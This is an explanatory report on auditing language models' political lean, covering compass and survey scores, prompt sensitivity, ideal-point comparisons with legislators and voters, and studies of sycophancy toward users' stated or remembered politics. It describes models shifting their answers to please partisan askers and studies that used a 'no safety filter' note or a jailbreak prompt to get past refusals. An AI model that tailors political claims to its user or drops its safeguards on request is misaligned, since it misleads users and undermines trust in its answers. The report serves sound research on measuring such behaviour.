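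The compass made GPT-3.5 look more biased than the survey did, and it exaggerated the cultural lean of both Mistral models and one Llama model. Two of GPT-3.5's answers show how the results can differ. It agreed with a compass statement that people who refuse available work should not expect society's support, which counts as right-wing, and with a survey statement that the government should do more to provide for everyone, which counts as left-wing. The two instruments still ranked the models broadly similarly. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.71 on the economic dimension and 0.60 on the cultural one.

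To say "exaggerates" is to assume that the survey's figure is closer to the truth. The survey is better documented, but its designers also wrote it for people, and questions that work well for people may still be poor predictors of what a chatbot writes. Faulborn and colleagues also discarded every reply that their labelling model classified with less than 90% confidence, which removed about a third of the data. If hedged replies were harder to label, discarding them would make the models look more opinionated than they were.

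### Separating refusal from lean

A score near zero on either instrument is hard to interpret because the model may take moderate positions or none at all. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by measuring avoidance and lean separately. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the respondent's level and each question's properties together.

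They wrote 105 statements about US economic and social issues and collected open-ended responses from GPT-3.5, Llama 3.2 1B, and left-wing and right-wing versions of both that they had fine-tuned themselves. Another model sorted each response into one of the four usual options or "prefer not to answer". The first stage uses a standard formula for the probability that a model avoids a given statement:

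P(avoid) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β)))

θ is the model's general tendency to avoid answering, and β is the level of θ at which it would avoid this particular statement half the time. α is how sharply the statement separates models that avoid it from models that answer. A model with θ = 1 has an 88% chance of avoiding a statement with α = 2 and β = 0, but a 12% chance if β is 2. The second stage uses only the responses that took a side, and estimates how far left or right they were.

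GPT-3.5 avoided taking a side 92.55% of the time and Llama 55.02%, while both fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 did so less than 2% of the time. Wachter and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models are much less biased than earlier studies claimed. They are right that forcing GPT-3.5 to choose a side would base its score on a kind of answer it rarely gave in their test. But a response that doesn't explicitly take a side can still favour one through its framing or choice of arguments.

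The avoidance rate also seems to depend on how the researchers asked. Faulborn and colleagues mostly let GPT-3.5 answer freely too, and it took sides often enough to score as clearly left-wing. The two studies used different prompts, statements and labelling models, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered. Wachter and colleagues call their work a pilot study, and their left-right scores are relative to the versions they fine-tuned, so different training data could have changed the scale.

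### Testing 300 set-ups

Since any single set-up can mislead, one solution is to sample a large number of them and report the average along with the spread. Debevc and colleagues did this with eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models. The set-ups varied in eight ways:

- the language, out of 14
- an optional note about the nature of the test
- the wording of the instruction
- whether the question or the options came first
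- how the prompt labelled the options (letters or numbers)
- the order of the options and labels
- the length of any political role the prompt assigned
- the wording of that role

Testing every combination would have taken 134,400 set-ups for each role, so Debevc and colleagues sampled 300 that covered every setting about evenly.

The variance of the score *C* across set-ups *s* then splits into two parts:

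Var(*C*) = E[Var(*C* | *s*)] + Var(E[*C* | *s*])

The first term is the model's uncertainty about which option to choose for a fixed prompt. The second is how much its average answer changes between prompts, which the researchers divided among the factors they varied. Language was one of the largest influences, often shifting scores by about 0.5 to 0.8 points. The wording of the instruction and the order of the options also had clear effects in every model except the smallest. Quantization, which means storing a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, had the least effect on the larger models.

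Setting the temperature to zero does not remove the uncertainty. In the four largest models, it made each choice less random but more sensitive to small changes in the prompt, so the total spread stayed about the same. Röttger and colleagues ran their tests at temperature zero, which may explain some of the instability they found.

A few settings had much larger effects than language. One of the optional notes told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In a separate English test, where the models wrote an answer before choosing an option, this note moved every model towards the authoritarian end by 0.59 to 3.12 points. For example, the models became more willing to agree with a claim of racial superiority. Letting the Qwen models reason at length before answering also seemed to shift their scores, which were 1.91 points further left and 1.54 points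 more libertarian than when the researchers read the probabilities directly. However, only 12 set-ups per model matched exactly.

The order of the options can affect the score. A model that always picked the first option, whatever the statement, would score about 4.4 points from the centre on the social axis. Debevc and colleagues therefore reversed the options, the labels or both in a balanced way, so that the effects of such habits average out to zero.

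This correction also makes a model that ignores the statements look like a centrist. Gemma 3 1B scored close to zero even though it chose a "strongly" option on 79% of the economic statements. Its answers pointed left exactly as often as right, as they would if it were guessing. Gemma 3 27B's answers pointed left on 71% of the economic statements and in the libertarian direction on 70% of the social ones, so its lean shows in the individual answers as well as in the total. Checking individual answers also helps reveal strong opposing positions that cancel out in the total.

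It is still unclear whether a shift between languages reflects different politics or just translation. Debevc and colleagues favour translation and uneven training as the explanation, because the political roles kept roughly the same relative positions in every language. Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, found a more consistent pattern with a different questionnaire, the 30-statement F-scale, which measures authoritarian attitudes. They gave it to eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and scores were generally more authoritarian in Mandarin than in English. On a six-point scale, Llama 4 Maverick's agreement that an insult to honour should always be punished rose from 1.33 in English to 3.00 in Mandarin.

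### A worked example

Suppose an auditor gives the compass to one model in eight set-ups and gets these invented economic scores, each the average of ten runs.

| Set-up | Economic score |
|---|---|
| "What is your opinion of this statement?" | −1.6 |
| "What is your view of this statement?" | −2.2 |
| "State your opinion of this statement." | −3.1 |
| "How do you perceive this statement?" | −0.4 |
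| First question, options in reverse order | +0.5 |
| First question, options numbered instead of lettered | −1.1 |
| First question, in French | −2.7 |
| First question, after a note that this is a political test | −1.8 |

The mean is −1.55 and the standard deviation is 1.19. With eight set-ups, the 95% confidence interval is −1.55 ± 2.365 × 1.19/√8, or about −2.5 to −0.6. The auditor can report that the model leans left on average across set-ups like these, probably by a modest amount.

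With only one set-up, the conclusion would have depended on which one the auditor happened to choose. The model scores clearly on the left with "State your opinion" and slightly to the right of centre when the options are reversed. More repetition would not have helped, because repeating one prompt measures only the randomness of sampling. If all ten runs of "State your opinion" fell between −3.3 and −2.9, the auditor would get a very narrow interval around −3.1.

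The confidence interval is for the average, so a new set-up could easily fall outside it. A 95% prediction interval for the next set-up runs from about −4.5 to +1.4, or from firmly left to slightly right. Both intervals are calculated as if the eight set-ups were a random sample of the reasonable ways to ask the questions. One French version is far too little evidence for any claim about languages in general.

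### Using the result

A carefully run compass test can support a claim about one model version, on one date, in the set-ups the auditor sampled. Röttger and colleagues call this a local claim and recommend making no other kind. The test is more useful for comparisons, such as checking whether an update moved a model, when the auditor asks both versions in the same ways. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the compass as a consistent and manageable basis for comparing many models, but limits its conclusions to positions on the compass. The moderate agreement between compass and survey rankings gives this defence some support, though a small difference between two models could disappear with other questions.

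The evidence for the general direction of the lean is also good. Rozado, Faulborn and colleagues, and Debevc and colleagues used different questions, prompts and scoring methods, and all found that instruction-tuned models tended to score left of centre. They disagree about how far left, and none tested the strongest models of December 2026.

Even a precise score would not show whether a model is left of the public, because the centre of the compass is not the median voter's position. It also would not show much about the model's behaviour in everyday use, since few people ask a chatbot to choose between "agree" and "strongly agree". A newspaper that wants to know whether a model slants its summaries of budget debates will learn more by testing it on that task.

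## Testing whether answers change with the person asking

Debevc and colleagues varied eight features of the compass test, but none of their prompts identified the person asking. Users often reveal something about their politics, either outright or through earlier messages. If a model adjusts its answers to suit them, its score on an anonymous questionnaire is a poor guide to how it would answer a user who has revealed conservative or liberal views.

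### Sycophancy and the interviewer effect

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to fit its answers to what it infers the user wants to hear. Developers probably encourage it by accident when they train models on human ratings, because raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agreement sycophancy, or flattering the user, from perspective sycophancy, or adopting the user's viewpoint. A chatbot that explains a budget dispute in conservative terms to a conservative shows perspective sycophancy even if it endorses no position.

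People also give different answers in surveys depending on who seems to be asking, which researchers call the interviewer effect. In 1988, for example, Anderson, Silver and Abramson examined how Black Americans' answers about race varied with the race of the interviewer. A polling company can measure the effect by assigning interviewers at random, while an auditor of language models only needs to change one sentence of the prompt.

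### Changing only the asker

In April 2026, Törnberg and Schimmel's *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* tested whether six models change their answers depending on who is asking: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. Newer models have since overtaken all six. The questions came from the Political Compass Test, Pew's 25-question Political Typology quiz, and 1,540 items from Pew's American Trends Panel, which panel members had answered between 2017 and 2021.

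The models first answered every question with no information about the asker, and leaned left on all three instruments. They were then tested under six conditions on the compass, the quiz and the 500 panel questions that most divided Democrats from Republicans. In one condition, the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." Another replaced "conservative Republican" with "progressive Democrat." The questions and answer options were the same in every condition. The experiment collected 30,990 responses.

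By default, 70–77% of each model's answers to the 500 partisan questions were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans'. The share rose to 85–93% when the asker was a progressive Democrat and fell to 14–43% when the asker was a conservative Republican. On the compass, five of the six models crossed from left to right of centre when the asker was a conservative Republican. The sixth, GPT-4o, also moved right but stayed left of centre.

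One objection is that "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" sounds a little like an instruction to answer as a conservative Republican would. In *GermanPartiesQA* (2024), telling older models "I am" a certain politician affected their answers about as much as telling them "You are" that politician, which gives the objection some support. But Törnberg and Schimmel also tried "I'm a researcher at the Heritage Foundation studying policy attitudes", which names a conservative think tank and is much harder to read as a role. This also moved answers to the right, though by less. Role-play may therefore explain part of the shift, but probably not all of it.

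### Measuring the distance to each party

To decide which party an answer was closer to, Törnberg and Schimmel used the Wasserstein distance. It measures how much of one set of answers would have to move, and how far along the scale, to match another set. For *K* equally spaced options, the version that runs from 0 to 1 is

*W* = Σ |*F*(*k*) − *G*(*k*)| / (*K* − 1),

summed over *k* from 1 to *K* − 1. *F*(*k*) and *G*(*k*) are the shares of each group choosing option *k* or a lower one.

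Suppose a question has four options, ordered from most left-wing to most right-wing. Democrats split 30%, 45%, 20% and 5% across them, and Republicans 5%, 20%, 40% and 35%. If a model picks the second option, its distance is (0.30 + 0.25 + 0.05) / 3 = 0.20 from the Democrats and 0.38 from the Republicans, so its answer counts as closer to Democrats. No single answer could be closer to these Democrats than 0.20, because they disagree among themselves.

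### Is the shift really eight times larger to the right?

Törnberg and Schimmel report that the models moved 8.0 times as far towards a conservative asker as towards a progressive one. The models' average distance from Republicans fell by 0.081 when the asker was a conservative Republican, while their average distance from Democrats fell by 0.010 when the asker was a progressive Democrat.

The ratio is unreliable because its denominator, the shift towards the progressive asker, is close to zero. When the researchers averaged four runs, that shift almost disappeared, which makes the ratio meaningless. The distance measure also misses some movement to the left. In the example above, a model that switches from the second option to the first has moved left, but its distance from Democrats rises from 0.20 to 0.33, so the study would count the switch as a move away from the progressive asker.

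The two shifts look more alike when each is measured against the largest shift possible. At the midpoint of each reported range, the models' answers were closer to Democrats on about 73.5% of questions at baseline, 89% for the progressive and 28.5% for the conservative. The rise was 15.5 of a possible 26.5 points (58%), and the fall was 45 of a possible 73.5 (61%). Midpoints can differ from averages, so the calculation is rough, but it suggests that much of the asymmetry comes from where the models started.

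Newer tests differ on whether liberal or conservative users shift models' answers more. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gave models a short biography of the user, then asked them questions from US, British and Australian election surveys. Compared with an ideologically neutral biography, a liberal one moved the answers of six of the eight models further than a conservative one did. On a five-point scale, Claude Haiku 5.5's answers moved 0.46 points towards the liberal side with the liberal biography and 0.16 points towards the conservative side with the conservative one.

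Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, found the opposite in the news sources cited by six current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. A stored note that the user was a Republican moved the balance of the first three citations 0.125 to the right, on a scale from −1 to +1. A note that the user was a Democrat moved it 0.035 to the left, which was not statistically significant. Hagar suggests that the models had less room to move left because their citations already leaned that way, but the default scores were only −0.10 to −0.36, and every set of search results contained three left-leaning articles, so the citations could have moved much further left. The models clearly respond to stated politics, but there is no general rule that they shift further for conservatives.

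### What the correlation of +0.80 can settle

Across the six models, those that leaned furthest left by default also moved furthest right for the conservative asker, with a correlation of +0.80. Törnberg and Schimmel call this a sign of accommodation, meaning the models adjust to their audience. They use it to argue against the idea that training has made models resist conservative cues, since a resistant model should move less.

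The correlation of +0.80 between a model's starting point and its movement cannot separate accommodation from a ceiling effect. The paper acknowledges that a ceiling-and-floor explanation predicts the same pattern. Suppose three models start 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 to the left of centre, and all end 0.3 to the right when a conservative asks. They have moved 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Because movement is measured from the starting point, the correlation between the two is exactly +1. With only six models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of +0.80 runs from about zero to +0.98.

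The experiment itself is the better evidence for accommodation, because the answers changed when only the asker changed. An auditor could test whether the models shift further in one direction than the other by using only questions whose default answer is in the middle of the scale, which leaves equal room to move either way.

### Who the models think is asking

Törnberg and Schimmel propose that the default lean is partly sycophancy, because the models assume that an anonymous questionnaire comes from someone who wants left-wing answers. To test this, they took the 30 most partisan questions and asked each model which option the asker wanted to hear, then asked for its own answer. With no information about the asker, the models named the option most typical of Democrats 75% of the time. This rose to 87% when the asker was a progressive Democrat and fell to 19% when the asker was a conservative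 Republican.

This fits the proposal, but it also fits a left-leaning model that treats its own answers as the ones other people want. When Törnberg and Schimmel instead asked the models to describe the likely asker, 94% of the 353 usable replies mentioned a researcher, pollster, academic or similar figure. The models placed this person at an average of 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly the centre. If they predict that a centrist wants Democratic answers, their lean could be causing that prediction rather than resulting from it.

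The "academic auditor" condition leaves the same ambiguity. When the prompt introduced the asker as a university researcher auditing AI, each model's share of answers closer to Democrats stayed within five points of its default. This shows that not every introduction shifts the answers. The models might already answer by default as if an academic were asking, but it might equally be that introductions without political content don't affect their answers.

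A more useful test is to replace the supposed academic with someone else. Törnberg and Schimmel tried a student, a retiree and an "ordinary American" on the 30 most partisan questions. The retiree and the ordinary American increased the models' distance from Democrats by 0.032 and 0.035, compared with 0.469 for the conservative Republican, and the student had almost no effect. If the default lean came mostly from tailoring answers to academics, presenting the asker as a retiree should have reduced it much more. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the lean is real under default prompts and do not claim that it would vanish under a neutral one. The evidence supports a real default lean that an explicit political label can override.

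### An audit in people's own accounts

Few users begin a question by stating their party, so the Algorithms+Elections Project's audit before the November 2026 midterms tested whether ChatGPT's memory of a user's earlier conversations changes its answers. The 160 participants, from Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, installed a browser extension that sent each question through their own accounts twice with memory on and twice with memory off. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 rated each answer from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans), without being told which answers had used memory.

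With memory on, answers moved an average of 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party, or a little under a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. The gap between memory-on and memory-off answers was 0.12 standard deviations larger than the gap between two answers in the same setting, which measures ordinary random variation.

Some individual changes were much larger. One Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer was rated −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. But only two of the voting-advice answers recommended a candidate outright, both with memory on. The researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources, and they attribute the slant to what the answers emphasised. They call these results preliminary.

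### Why the effect is smaller outside the laboratory

A shift that moves most models across the political centre is plainly larger than a shift of a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. The two effects are in different units, though, so their ratio would be meaningless.

The most likely reason is that memory usually gives a weaker signal than a party label. Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of chat history from 38 people and asked them to rate political explanations written with and without that history. With it, the explanations reflected users' views more closely only when the model had correctly inferred those views, and then by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. GPT-4.1 Mini inferred the user's politics at least somewhat accurately for 71% of participants, and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%. Hagar found no significant effect from a note that the user was a college professor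 or a real estate broker, although people in those jobs lean strongly towards different parties.

An average over all users includes people whose memory contains nothing political. If only one participant in four had revealed their politics, a shift of 0.40 standard deviations among them would produce the observed average of 0.10.

The type of question also matters. Törnberg and Schimmel chose the most divisive items they had and made the models pick one option, whereas the Princeton participants asked things like how tariffs had affected the country. Long answers to such questions can differ slightly in emphasis while taking the same side. Turning memory off also doesn't make a user anonymous, because ChatGPT can often still see a name and approximate location. Any adjustment based on those would appear with memory on or off, so it would cancel out in the comparison.

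Newer models may also adjust their answers less to the person asking. In tests by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, the gap between answers to liberals and conservatives was 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna, compared with 0.83 to 1.48 for six models with downloadable weights. This is only weak evidence of an age effect, because the models also differ in size and developer.

### Adding the asker to an audit

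An auditor can repeat the same questions with different information about the user, and keep everything else fixed.

| Information about the asker | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | The question alone | The default answer |
| An irrelevant fact | Keeps a houseplant | Whether any added sentence matters |
| A party | Identifies as a Democrat, or as a Republican | The response to a stated identity |
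| An opinion | Argues for or against a policy, with no party named | The response to a stated view |
| An indirect clue | Works as a professor, or as an estate agent | The response to a guess about politics |

A user's party and stated opinions need separate tests. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 13 models comment on invented news items. The models that shifted most in response to a user's identity tended to shift least in response to a user's opinion. Kimi K2.5 shifted strongly towards the politics it associated with a user's profile, but slightly away from opinions the user stated. Vocabulary can also be a clue to a user's politics. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that swapping terms such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants" reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of matched pairs for downloadable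 models and 4.2% for closed ones.

The report should give both the default score and the gap between the model's scores for Democratic and Republican users. Suppose two models both score −0.30 by default. One scores −0.35 for Democrats and +0.15 for Republicans, a gap of 0.50, while the other scores −0.32 and −0.28, a gap of 0.04. An ordinary audit would rate them the same, although only the first gives the two groups noticeably different answers. Whether that gap is a fault depends on the reference point, but a factual claim that changes with the user's party is an accuracy problem whatever the reference point.

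A test needs to count refusals separately for each kind of user, because comparing only the usable answers could hide a difference in who gets an answer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable answers to only 59% of the prompts with biographies, and it failed more often when the user was conservative.

Models may not answer simulated users the way they answer real accounts. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, compared ordinary API tests with answers from 800 people's ChatGPT and Gemini accounts. When a short user profile was added to the API prompt, recommendations tended to vary even more than they did across the real accounts. The questions weren't political, but an auditor using invented profiles could overstate personalisation in the same way. Auditors should therefore check a sample of their results in real accounts.

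## Comparing a model with voters and legislators issue by issue

A questionnaire like the compass measures a model's distance from a zero point that the questionnaire's publishers chose. To compare a model with real people, researchers give it questions that those people have already answered, such as bills in Congress or items from a national survey. They then use the patterns of votes or answers to estimate an ideal point, or position on a political scale, for the model and each person.

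### From a table of votes to a scale

The comparison starts with a table that has a row for each actor and a column for each vote. In this invented example, four legislators and a language model vote on the same four bills.

| | Raise the minimum wage | Tax carbon | Ban assault rifles | Name a post office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Baker | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Clark | Yes | No | No | Yes |
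| Davis | No | No | No | Yes |
| Model | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The votes put the legislators in order without anyone deciding beforehand which bills are left-wing. Adams and Davis disagree on every contested bill, and Baker and Clark fall between them. The post office bill adds no information because everybody supports it.

The model does not fit this order. It supports the rifle ban, which only Adams backed, but opposes the carbon tax, which Baker backed. If the three contested bills count equally, the model gets the same score as Baker, even though they disagree on two of the bills.

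Real tables have thousands of cells and many votes that break the pattern, so researchers use a statistical model:

1. Give each actor a position *θ*. Give each vote a discrimination *β*, which is how sharply it separates the two ends of the scale, and a cut-off *c*, which reflects how hard the proposal is to support.
2. Calculate the probability of a yes vote as Φ(*βθ* − *c*), where Φ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1 using the normal curve.
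3. Adjust all the positions, discriminations and cut-offs together until they fit the recorded votes as well as possible.
4. Fix the direction and units, since the votes alone cannot show which end is the left.

With *β* = 1.5 and *c* = 0, an actor at *θ* = 1 has a 93% chance of voting yes and an actor at −1 has a 7% chance. With *β* = 0, both have the same chance, so we can't infer their positions from the vote.

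### The trouble with models that say yes

A simple count of how often a model agrees with each legislator can mislead when the model approves of nearly everything. In *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had four models vote on 5,555 contested resolutions that the UN General Assembly adopted between 1946 and 2025. GPT-5 supported 97.3% of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 88.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 77.8% and DeepSeek's chat model 37.8%.

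Chupilkin coded support as 1, abstention as 0 and opposition as −1, and measured agreement between a model *m* and a country *c* over *N* shared votes as

*S* = 1 − Σ(*y*ₘ − *y*꜀)² / 4*N*.

This score is 1 for identical votes and 0 for always opposite votes. For 2001–2025, it placed GPT-5, Claude and Gemini closest to China among the five permanent members of the Security Council, but the ideal-point estimates placed the same three models closest to Russia. China supported 84.8% of all the resolutions, so a model that usually votes yes will often match China's vote, whatever the subject.

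The United States was the furthest of the five from these three models under both methods. But the ideal-point model doesn't account for an actor's general tendency to vote yes, so it only partly solves the problem. A language model that supports almost everything will also support the many resolutions that the United States opposed. That may be why DeepSeek's model, which opposed 44.8% of the resolutions, came out closest to France. Chupilkin used a single English prompt and collected one answer per resolution. A test with reversed resolutions would help separate foreign-policy views from a habit of approval.

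### The same model among legislators and among voters

Aldahoul and colleagues placed 43 models among American politicians and voters, using the models' answers from April and May 2026. For Congress, they used 1,221 floor votes cast by 1,327 members since 2007. They told each model to pretend to be a member of the House, described the bill, and asked for "Yay", "Nay" or "Abstain". The models' positions covered nearly the whole range between the two parties. The most conservative included GPT-5.4 and GLM 5 Turbo, which comes from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

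The comparison with voters used 46 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 Americans. Each model was told to pretend to be a voter. Principal component analysis reduced the answers to one dimension, the weighted sum of answers that varies most between respondents. Strong Republicans averaged about +4.2 on this scale and strong Democrats about −3. Every model fell on the Democratic side. GLM 5 Turbo was now among the most liberal, well beyond the average strong Democrat.

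A company could therefore cite the same study to describe GLM 5 Turbo as one of the most conservative models or one of the most liberal. The change in comparison group may explain only part of the difference, because the role, the questions and the statistical method also changed. Aldahoul and colleagues note that a bill's text rarely makes its partisan direction obvious. A model that can't identify which party supports a bill may vote with each party some of the time and look moderate.

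GLM 5 Turbo's position among voters also depends heavily on one prompt. The model gave no usable answers without the instruction to pretend, and it answered only 19% of the questions when the prompt kept the voter role but reworded the instruction.

Most models were steadier. For the 33 that kept answering at least half the questions, the researchers used Cohen's kappa to measure how well the new answers matched the old ones. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa averaged 0.77 after rewording, 0.72 without the pretence, and 0.62 when the prompt asked for an answer "as an LLM".

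A model can receive a precise-looking ideal point even when its answers mean very little. The small Llama 3.2 1B was among the most liberal models on the congressional scale, but a simpler count of agreement with each party in one Congress put it among the most Republican. When the researchers shuffled the answer options, its votes on bills showed no more than chance agreement, so neither result is much evidence of its politics.

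The study also reports that models are very liberal on a second dimension of congressional voting, which the researchers link to civil rights. Their description is contradictory because it identifies the upper end of this dimension with conservative views, but places most models above the Republicans and calls those models liberal. The result is hard to use until someone settles which end is conservative.

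### Where the models stand on each issue

The single voter dimension explains 32% of the variation in people's answers, so someone can easily be liberal on one issue and conservative on another. Aldahoul and colleagues therefore also scored each issue separately, on the scale where 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 is the average strong Republican. Across all models, about half of the positions were left of 0 and about 3% were right of 1.

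The models leaned left most strongly on health care, government spending, climate and welfare, where a large majority were left of the average strong Democrat. On gun control, immigration and taxes, most fell between the two parties' averages.

Many strong Democrats are to the left of their group's average, so a model that is also to the left of it is not necessarily extreme. Someone who picks the liberal answer to every question on an issue will normally score to the left of that average, because at least a few strong Democrats pick a conservative answer. Each issue also has only a handful of questions, so few scores are possible. On health care, 32 of the 39 models in the 2022 comparison had the same score, −0.21.

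*IssueBench* (2025) found a similar pattern when models helped users write. The models it compared were closer to Democratic voters than to Republican voters on 17 of 20 American issues. On 10 issues they were more extreme than the voters of either party, mostly in the progressive direction. These 20 issues may not represent American politics as a whole, but because two such different methods agree, the lean is less likely to come only from the survey format.

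### How opposite positions cancel out

An overall average can hide large differences between a model and the public on individual issues. The table below gives three models' scores on four of the eight issues in the 2022 survey.

| | Median voter | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o | GLM 5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun control | 0.33 | 1.05 | −0.02 | 0.50 |
| Immigration | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.92 |
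| Abortion | 0.26 | 0.70 | −0.34 | 1.26 |
| Government spending | 0.25 | −0.24 | −0.24 | −1.23 |
| Average of all eight issues | 0.30 | 0.34 | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Average distance from the median voter | 0 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.99 |

Claude's average is only 0.04 from the median voter's, but on a typical issue it is 0.33 away. It is more conservative than the average strong Republican on gun control and more liberal than the average strong Democrat on spending, and these differences largely cancel out in the average. GPT-4o is to the left of the median voter on all eight issues, so its differences don't cancel out and its average is a fair summary of its positions. GLM 5 Turbo has a more moderate average than GPT-4o, but on a typical issue it is almost twice as far from the median voter as GPT-4o is.

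Claude's overall position also depends on how the answers are averaged. Counting all eight issues equally makes Claude look like the median voter. The study's overall score, which pools the 46 questions and gives more weight to those that best separate respondents, puts Claude close to the average weak Democrat.

Some of these positions may reflect the particular questions in the survey. When Aldahoul and colleagues repeated the exercise with the 2024 survey, Claude's abortion score fell from 0.70 to −0.21, and GLM 5 Turbo's fell from 1.26 to 0.08. Claude's score on gun control remained conservative, at 0.99 on a combined set of gun and police questions. An auditor should see a position recur across different questions before calling it the model's view on an issue.

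Such strong offsetting was also fairly unusual. Only 10 of the 39 models were to the right of the average strong Republican on any of the eight issues in 2022. The others were mostly liberal or in between, so their averages more often hide differences in degree than opposing positions.

### An inconsistency measure that repeats the average

Aldahoul and colleagues write in their abstract that the models are moderate like many voters, with strong positions that offset one another. To test this, they coded each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, then measured inconsistency as the variance of each respondent's 46 answers.

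This variance contains no information beyond the average. Variance is the mean of the squared values minus the square of the mean. Every squared value here is 1, so

variance = 1 − *m*²,

where *m* is the respondent's average answer. If *p* is the share of conservative answers, this is the same as 4*p*(1 − *p*). A respondent who gives 20% conservative answers scores 0.64 no matter which questions they are, and so does one who gives 80%.

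The measure therefore can't distinguish a confused respondent from a consistent centrist. If ten questions were arranged so that someone exactly in the middle of the scale gave five liberal and five conservative answers, the variance would be 1, the highest possible, even though the answers could be perfectly predictable from that person's position. In the table of bills, Baker and the model have the same variance on the three contested votes, although only the model breaks the pattern.

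Even taken at face value, the figures don't support the comparison with moderate voters. The models' average variance was 0.60, almost the same as the 0.61 for strong partisans and well below the median voter's 0.79. A variance of 0.60 means about 18% of answers go one way and 82% the other, while 0.79 means a split of about 27% to 73%. The results section describes the models as resembling strong partisans, but the introduction describes them as clustering around the median voter.

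For the congressional results, the researchers describe the models as splitting about evenly between the Republican and Democratic majority positions, but they report a median variance of 0.66 for bills. By the same formula, an even split would give a variance of 1, and 0.66 means that the model sided with one party about 79% of the time.

Keeping neutral answers in the data could make the variance more informative. If a share *n* of the answers is neutral and counts as 0, the variance becomes 1 − *n* − *m*². A model that gives 40% liberal, 10% conservative and 50% neutral answers has a variance of 0.41 with the neutral answers included and 0.64 without them. Aldahoul and colleagues asked for one-word answers with no neutral option, and in their comparison of base and instruction-tuned models they calculated the variance from valid answers only. A model that refused half the questions would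 therefore have the same variance as one that answered them all with the same proportions of liberal and conservative answers.

The second measure has a similar weakness. It uses how precisely a statistical model can locate each respondent, which depends largely on where the respondent is on the scale. It would be better to count the answers that a respondent's estimated position fails to predict, or to report the distances by issue, as in the table above.

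### Combining direction and consistency in one score

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, dealt with mixed answers by building a penalty for them into the score. They asked 43 models about four polarised topics: the presidential race, immigration, abortion, and which party handles various issues better. They repeated each prompt ten times and coded most answers as pro-Democrat, pro-Republican or neutral. The score is

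((*N*_Dem − *N*_Rep) / *N*_total) × (1 − *H* / log₂ 3).

*H* is the entropy of the answers, which measures how evenly they spread across the three categories. It is 0 when all the answers fall in one category and log₂ 3, or about 1.58, when they split equally. A score of +1 means every answer favoured the Democrats.

| Ten answers | Direction alone | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 neutral | 0 | 0 |
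| 5 Democratic, 5 Republican | 0 | 0 |
| 6 Democratic, 2 neutral, 2 Republican | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 8 Democratic, 2 neutral | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 10 Democratic | 1 | 1 |

The first two rows show that a score of zero is ambiguous, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. The third row is more troubling because a model that favours the Democrats three times as often as the Republicans has almost no measured lean. Reporting the three percentages would avoid both problems.

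The 41 models with usable scores averaged 0.23 and ranged from −0.39 to 1.00. Peng and colleagues classed 12 as centre-right, 19 as centre-left and 10 as left-leaning, counting a score of exactly zero as centre-left. The models date from 2023 and 2024. On average they gave valid answers only 66% of the time, even though the researchers used a jailbreak prompt to get around refusals when the ordinary prompt failed. The rate was 45% for closed models and 76% for open ones, so the scores for closed models are based on less evidence.

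Peng and colleagues also scored how much concern the models' answers expressed about less polarised topics, including discrimination and foreign policy. Answers from some models in the centre-right group expressed strong concern about discrimination, so a model's overall lean did not reliably predict its answers on a particular subject.

### Before and after instruction tuning

Aldahoul and colleagues also used the voter survey to investigate when in training the lean appears. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each version answered every question ten times, five of them with the options reversed, and the researchers kept its most common answer.

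In all three families, the tuned version was further left than the base version. On the 2022 survey the shift was 3.4 points for Qwen, 2.9 for Falcon and 1.0 for Llama, and the tuned versions scored close to the average strong Democrat. Results on the 2024 survey were similar. Llama moved least in 2022 because its base version already scored −1.73, between weak and strong Democrats, which suggests some of its lean came from the first stage of training.

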